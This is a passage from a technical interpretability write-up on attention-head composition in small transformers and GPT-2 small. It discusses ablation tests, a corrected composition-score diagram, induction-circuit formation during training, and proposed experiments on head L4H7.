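2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Record the loss, which now depends only on the path from the embeddings straight to the logits.
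3. Run it with the same fixed patterns and add the outputs saved in step 2. Every head now contributes, but none of these outputs includes another head's output in its values. Record the loss and save the heads' new outputs.
4. Run it once more and add the outputs saved in step 3. In a two-layer model, this restores the normal loss.

The drop in loss between steps 2 and 3 comes from heads acting separately, and the drop between steps 3 and 4 comes from value composition. If the losses at steps 2, 3 and 4 were 6.0, 4.1 and 4.0, separate heads would account for 1.9 and value composition for 0.1. In the real model, value composition had only a small effect, and the separate contributions of second-layer heads looked more important than those of first-layer heads.

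Fixing the attention patterns keeps the effects of key composition in every run, so the test can't show whether key composition matters. Elhage and colleagues note that a variant could isolate query or key composition, but report only the version for value composition. A direct test of the mechanism would remove p's output from h's keys and measure how much of the induction pattern remains.

Step 3 removes the first-layer heads' output from the values instead of replacing it with an average. Removal usually exaggerates a component's importance, which makes the small effect more convincing.

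### The corrected composition diagram

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the code behind their diagram of composition scores. The code reversed the order of matrices to save time, which works for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, on which the composition score is based. For example, let A and B be 2 × 2 matrices whose only nonzero entry is a 1, in the top right corner for A and the top left for B. Then AB is all zeros, but BA equals A.

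For key composition, the intended numerator was ‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖, where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head h and W_O and W_V to the earlier head p. The code instead moved a matrix from one end to the other and calculated, for instance, ‖W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O‖. The two quantities respond to different things:

- The intended product is large if h's keys read the directions in which p writes. This overlap appears in the product as W_K W_O.
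- The accidental product also requires h's queries to read the same directions that p reads for its values. This second overlap appears as W_V W_Qᵀ.

An induction head has both overlaps, because its query looks for the same information about a token that the previous-token head copies. The bug therefore highlighted induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

In the corrected diagram, the key connections from the previous-token head are as important as before, but the diagram shows more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which is consistent with the more complicated induction heads in other models.

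The correction undermines the claim that a single first-layer head accounts for all the significant composition. The bug affected only that diagram, so the main account of induction still stands. But the test for value composition now matters more, because the faulty diagram was the original reason for ignoring value composition.

### One source head or two

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They took the two first-layer heads with the highest previous-token scores and the two second-layer heads with the highest induction scores, then compared their key connections on two measures.

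The projection kernel showed strong connections between both previous-token heads and the top induction head, and all other connections were weak. The composition score showed a strong connection for only one of the two heads, and it was relatively high for many other pairs. The measures differ because the composition score depends mostly on the directions in which each head's weights are largest, whereas the projection kernel treats all directions equally. The second previous-token head may therefore overlap with the induction head's keys in many directions, but not in the strongest ones.

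Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the projection kernel captures the relationship more clearly. It does give a cleaner picture, but this doesn't show that the induction head uses the second source. Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram makes a second source plausible, but it describes a different model, where the second source is a head with a broader attention pattern.

To settle this, one could replace each previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's keys with its mean, first separately and then together. If neither replacement alone weakened the induction pattern much but the two together destroyed it, either source would be enough to sustain the pattern. If replacing the second source made no difference, alone or together with the first, it would have been correct to exclude that source based on the composition score.

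### Key composition during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed key composition while an induction circuit formed. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into stages. The boundaries are points where the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's complexity, briefly stops changing. The first four stages were as follows:

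| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position information and learns common sequences of three or four tokens. The heads of the future induction circuit begin to compose |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Their previous-token attention keeps rising, two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the model gets better at using earlier text |

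Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs. But some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token in the second stage, and they may have been involved in the model's improvement on common sequences during that stage. Still, composition began well before the second-layer heads showed an induction pattern.

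The stages appeared in all five training runs with different starting weights, but the detailed account of the heads comes from one run. Hoogland and colleagues also used composition scores to decide which first-layer heads belonged to the circuit, so citing those scores as evidence that they had picked the right heads would be circular.

Their appendix describes the induction score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which would make it a duplicate token score. The description is probably a slip, since they attribute the score to Olsson and colleagues, who measure attention to the token after that copy.

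A ranking by key composition at step 6,000 might therefore have picked out the right heads before they had their final roles. Their attention patterns would have shown little induction, and ablating them would have shown what they did at the time. In the later stages, the induction heads' composition with other first-layer heads fell, so some early connections were not part of the final circuit.

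### L4H7 and its high scores

L4H7 in GPT-2 small was also noticed because of its weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues diagrammed the 20 strongest connections of each type, as measured by the projection kernel. Many earlier heads connected strongly to L4H7's values, and L4H7 connected strongly to many later heads' keys. When they scored each head on all its connections, by type and direction, L4H7 ranked first for incoming values and outgoing keys. Its outgoing query and value scores were also high.

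L4H7's first place for incoming values is more striking because these summary scores do not correct for a head's layer. L4H7 has only 48 earlier heads to read from, while second-ranked L11H3 has 132.

Yamagiwa and colleagues reasoned that a head with such weights might be an identity head, which is their term for a head that attends to its own position. It would read what earlier heads had written there and write it in directions that later heads read. They tested this on repeated random tokens, where L4H7 gave an average of 0.358 of its attention to its own position. This identity score was the sixth-highest in the model, and the five heads with higher scores are all in the first two layers.

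The result only partly supports the prediction. An even spread of attention would give a score of 0.02 to 0.03, so L4H7 clearly favours its own position, but 64% of its attention goes elsewhere. The average also does not show whether L4H7 gives about a third of its attention to itself everywhere, or nearly all of it at a third of the positions. This measurement therefore cannot establish the claim in the paper's abstract that L4H7 acts as a hub "by functioning as an Identity Head".

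Other identity heads also rank highly for incoming or outgoing connections, both in GPT-2 small and in BLOOM-560M, a larger model with a different architecture. This suggests that being an identity head is related to ranking highly for connections. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open whether L4H7 is special among these heads.

### What a relay could add to the residual stream

If L4H7 only passed information on, it would be redundant, because anything an earlier head writes at a position stays in the stream there, and later heads can read it directly. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge this and say further analysis is needed to separate L4H7's contribution from what the stream carries anyway.

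To be useful, L4H7 would have to change the information in some way. Suppose an earlier head has written a signal of strength 1 along a direction u, and L4H7 gives its own position a weight of 0.358. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the rest of its attention, there are several possibilities:

| What L4H7's OV circuit does with u | Signal along u afterwards | Signal along another direction, w |
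|---|---|---|
| Writes it along u at the same strength | 1.358 | 0 |
| Writes it along w instead | 1 | 0.358 |
| Writes it along u with the sign reversed | 0.642 | 0 |

In the first case, L4H7 amplifies the signal. In the second, it makes the signal available to later heads that read w but not u, which is the most natural meaning of "relay". In the third, it partly erases the signal. The projection kernel does not depend on the size or sign of the weights, so L4H7's high scores are compatible with all three cases.

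Erasure is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues found signs of it in other heads that attend mainly to the current token. A quick first check would be to calculate the eigenvalues of L4H7's OV circuit. Mostly positive eigenvalues would suggest that the head amplifies signals, and mostly negative ones would suggest that it erases them. If L4H7 moves signals to new directions, the eigenvalues may be small even though the OV matrix is large. The weights would still not show which signals are present in real text.

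### A different label from the sparse-autoencoder survey

In the survey that used sparse autoencoders to examine all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the annotator described L4H7 as a weak or non-standard duplicate token head and did not call it an identity head. All ten of the features examined for L4H7 seemed related, so it is one of the survey's 14 candidates for a head with a single role.

The pattern scores do not obviously agree. On repeated random tokens, L4H7 is not among the ten heads with the highest duplicate token scores, and the tenth scores only 0.023, so L4H7 hardly attends to earlier copies of the current token in that test. But Yamagiwa and colleagues' test sequences had no start marker, which can make the scores of such heads misleadingly low.

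Both descriptions could also be correct. Suppose a passage contains "Mary" twice. At the second "Mary", L3H0 attends to the first and writes information about the repetition. If L4H7 then attends from the second "Mary" to that same position, it can read what L3H0 wrote and pass it on. L4H7's features would respond to repeated names even though the head had not attended to the earlier occurrence.

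This explanation is a conjecture, but it is easy to check. For repeated tokens in ordinary text that begins with a start marker, one could compare L4H7's attention to the current token with its attention to the earlier copy. A large weight on the earlier copy would support the survey's label in its usual sense, while a large weight on the current token would fit the relay explanation. If that explanation is right, removing L3H0's output from L4H7's values should also weaken the features for repetition.

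### Proposed experiments on L4H7

Current evidence shows only part of where L4H7 attends, not when it acts, what it writes or how this affects the model's output. The three experiments below are proposals, not published results. Each would use ordinary text and should include other layer 4 heads with low incoming value scores as controls.

The first is mean ablation. One would replace L4H7's output with its average over many passages and record the change in loss at every token. If the loss hardly changed anywhere, the model would not need the information L4H7 carries, at least when other components can compensate. If the loss rose mainly at repeated tokens, that would support the survey's label. If mean ablation barely changed the loss but zero ablation raised it a lot, L4H7 would mainly supply a constant.

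Replacing L4H7's output with its mean for the current token, rather than its mean over all text, would test the relay explanation more closely. This preserves anything that depends only on the token. The test would be limited to tokens that occur often enough to give a reliable average. If the model performed as well as usual, L4H7 would be passing on little beyond the token's identity. Its large connections from earlier heads would then matter little, because what those heads write usually depends on the surrounding text.

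The second experiment is to restrict L4H7 to attending to its own position. The better way to do this is to keep the real weight on the current position and replace the contribution from all other positions with its mean. Setting the weight on the current position to 1 everywhere would be simpler, but it would make that position's contribution about 2.8 times its usual average strength. The share of L4H7's effect that remains could then be calculated as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7, but using the rise in loss instead of the KL divergence. If the loss rose by 0.002 in this test and by 0.010 under mean ablation, the share would be 80%. A share near 100% would mean that the identity description covers most of what the head does, while a share near zero would mean that the head's useful work depends on the 64% of its attention that goes elsewhere. The ratio would be meaningless if mean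 ablation had no measurable effect.

The third experiment would cut L4H7's outgoing connections. It would replace the head's output with its mean when computing the keys of all 84 later heads, leaving the output intact for their queries, their values and the rest of the model. It would then do the same for the queries and for the values, each separately. If L4H7's outgoing scores reflect what the model uses, cutting the keys should have a large effect. If cutting the values had an effect and cutting the keys had none, L4H7 would affect what later heads move but not where they attend.

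If one of these cuts has an effect, a narrower version can test whether the signal passes through L4H7 or goes directly through the residual stream. Suppose an earlier head a writes to L4H7's values, and a later head b has keys that read from L4H7. The first test replaces a's output with its mean in L4H7's values only, and passes the resulting change on to b's keys. The second restores L4H7 to normal and makes the same replacement directly in b's keys. If only the first replacement changes b's attention, b depends on the version of the signal that passes through L4H7. If only the second does, b reads the signal directly from the stream rather than through L4H7. If both do, each route carries something that b uses. If neither does, the connection may be unused on that text, or b may get the same information from another head.
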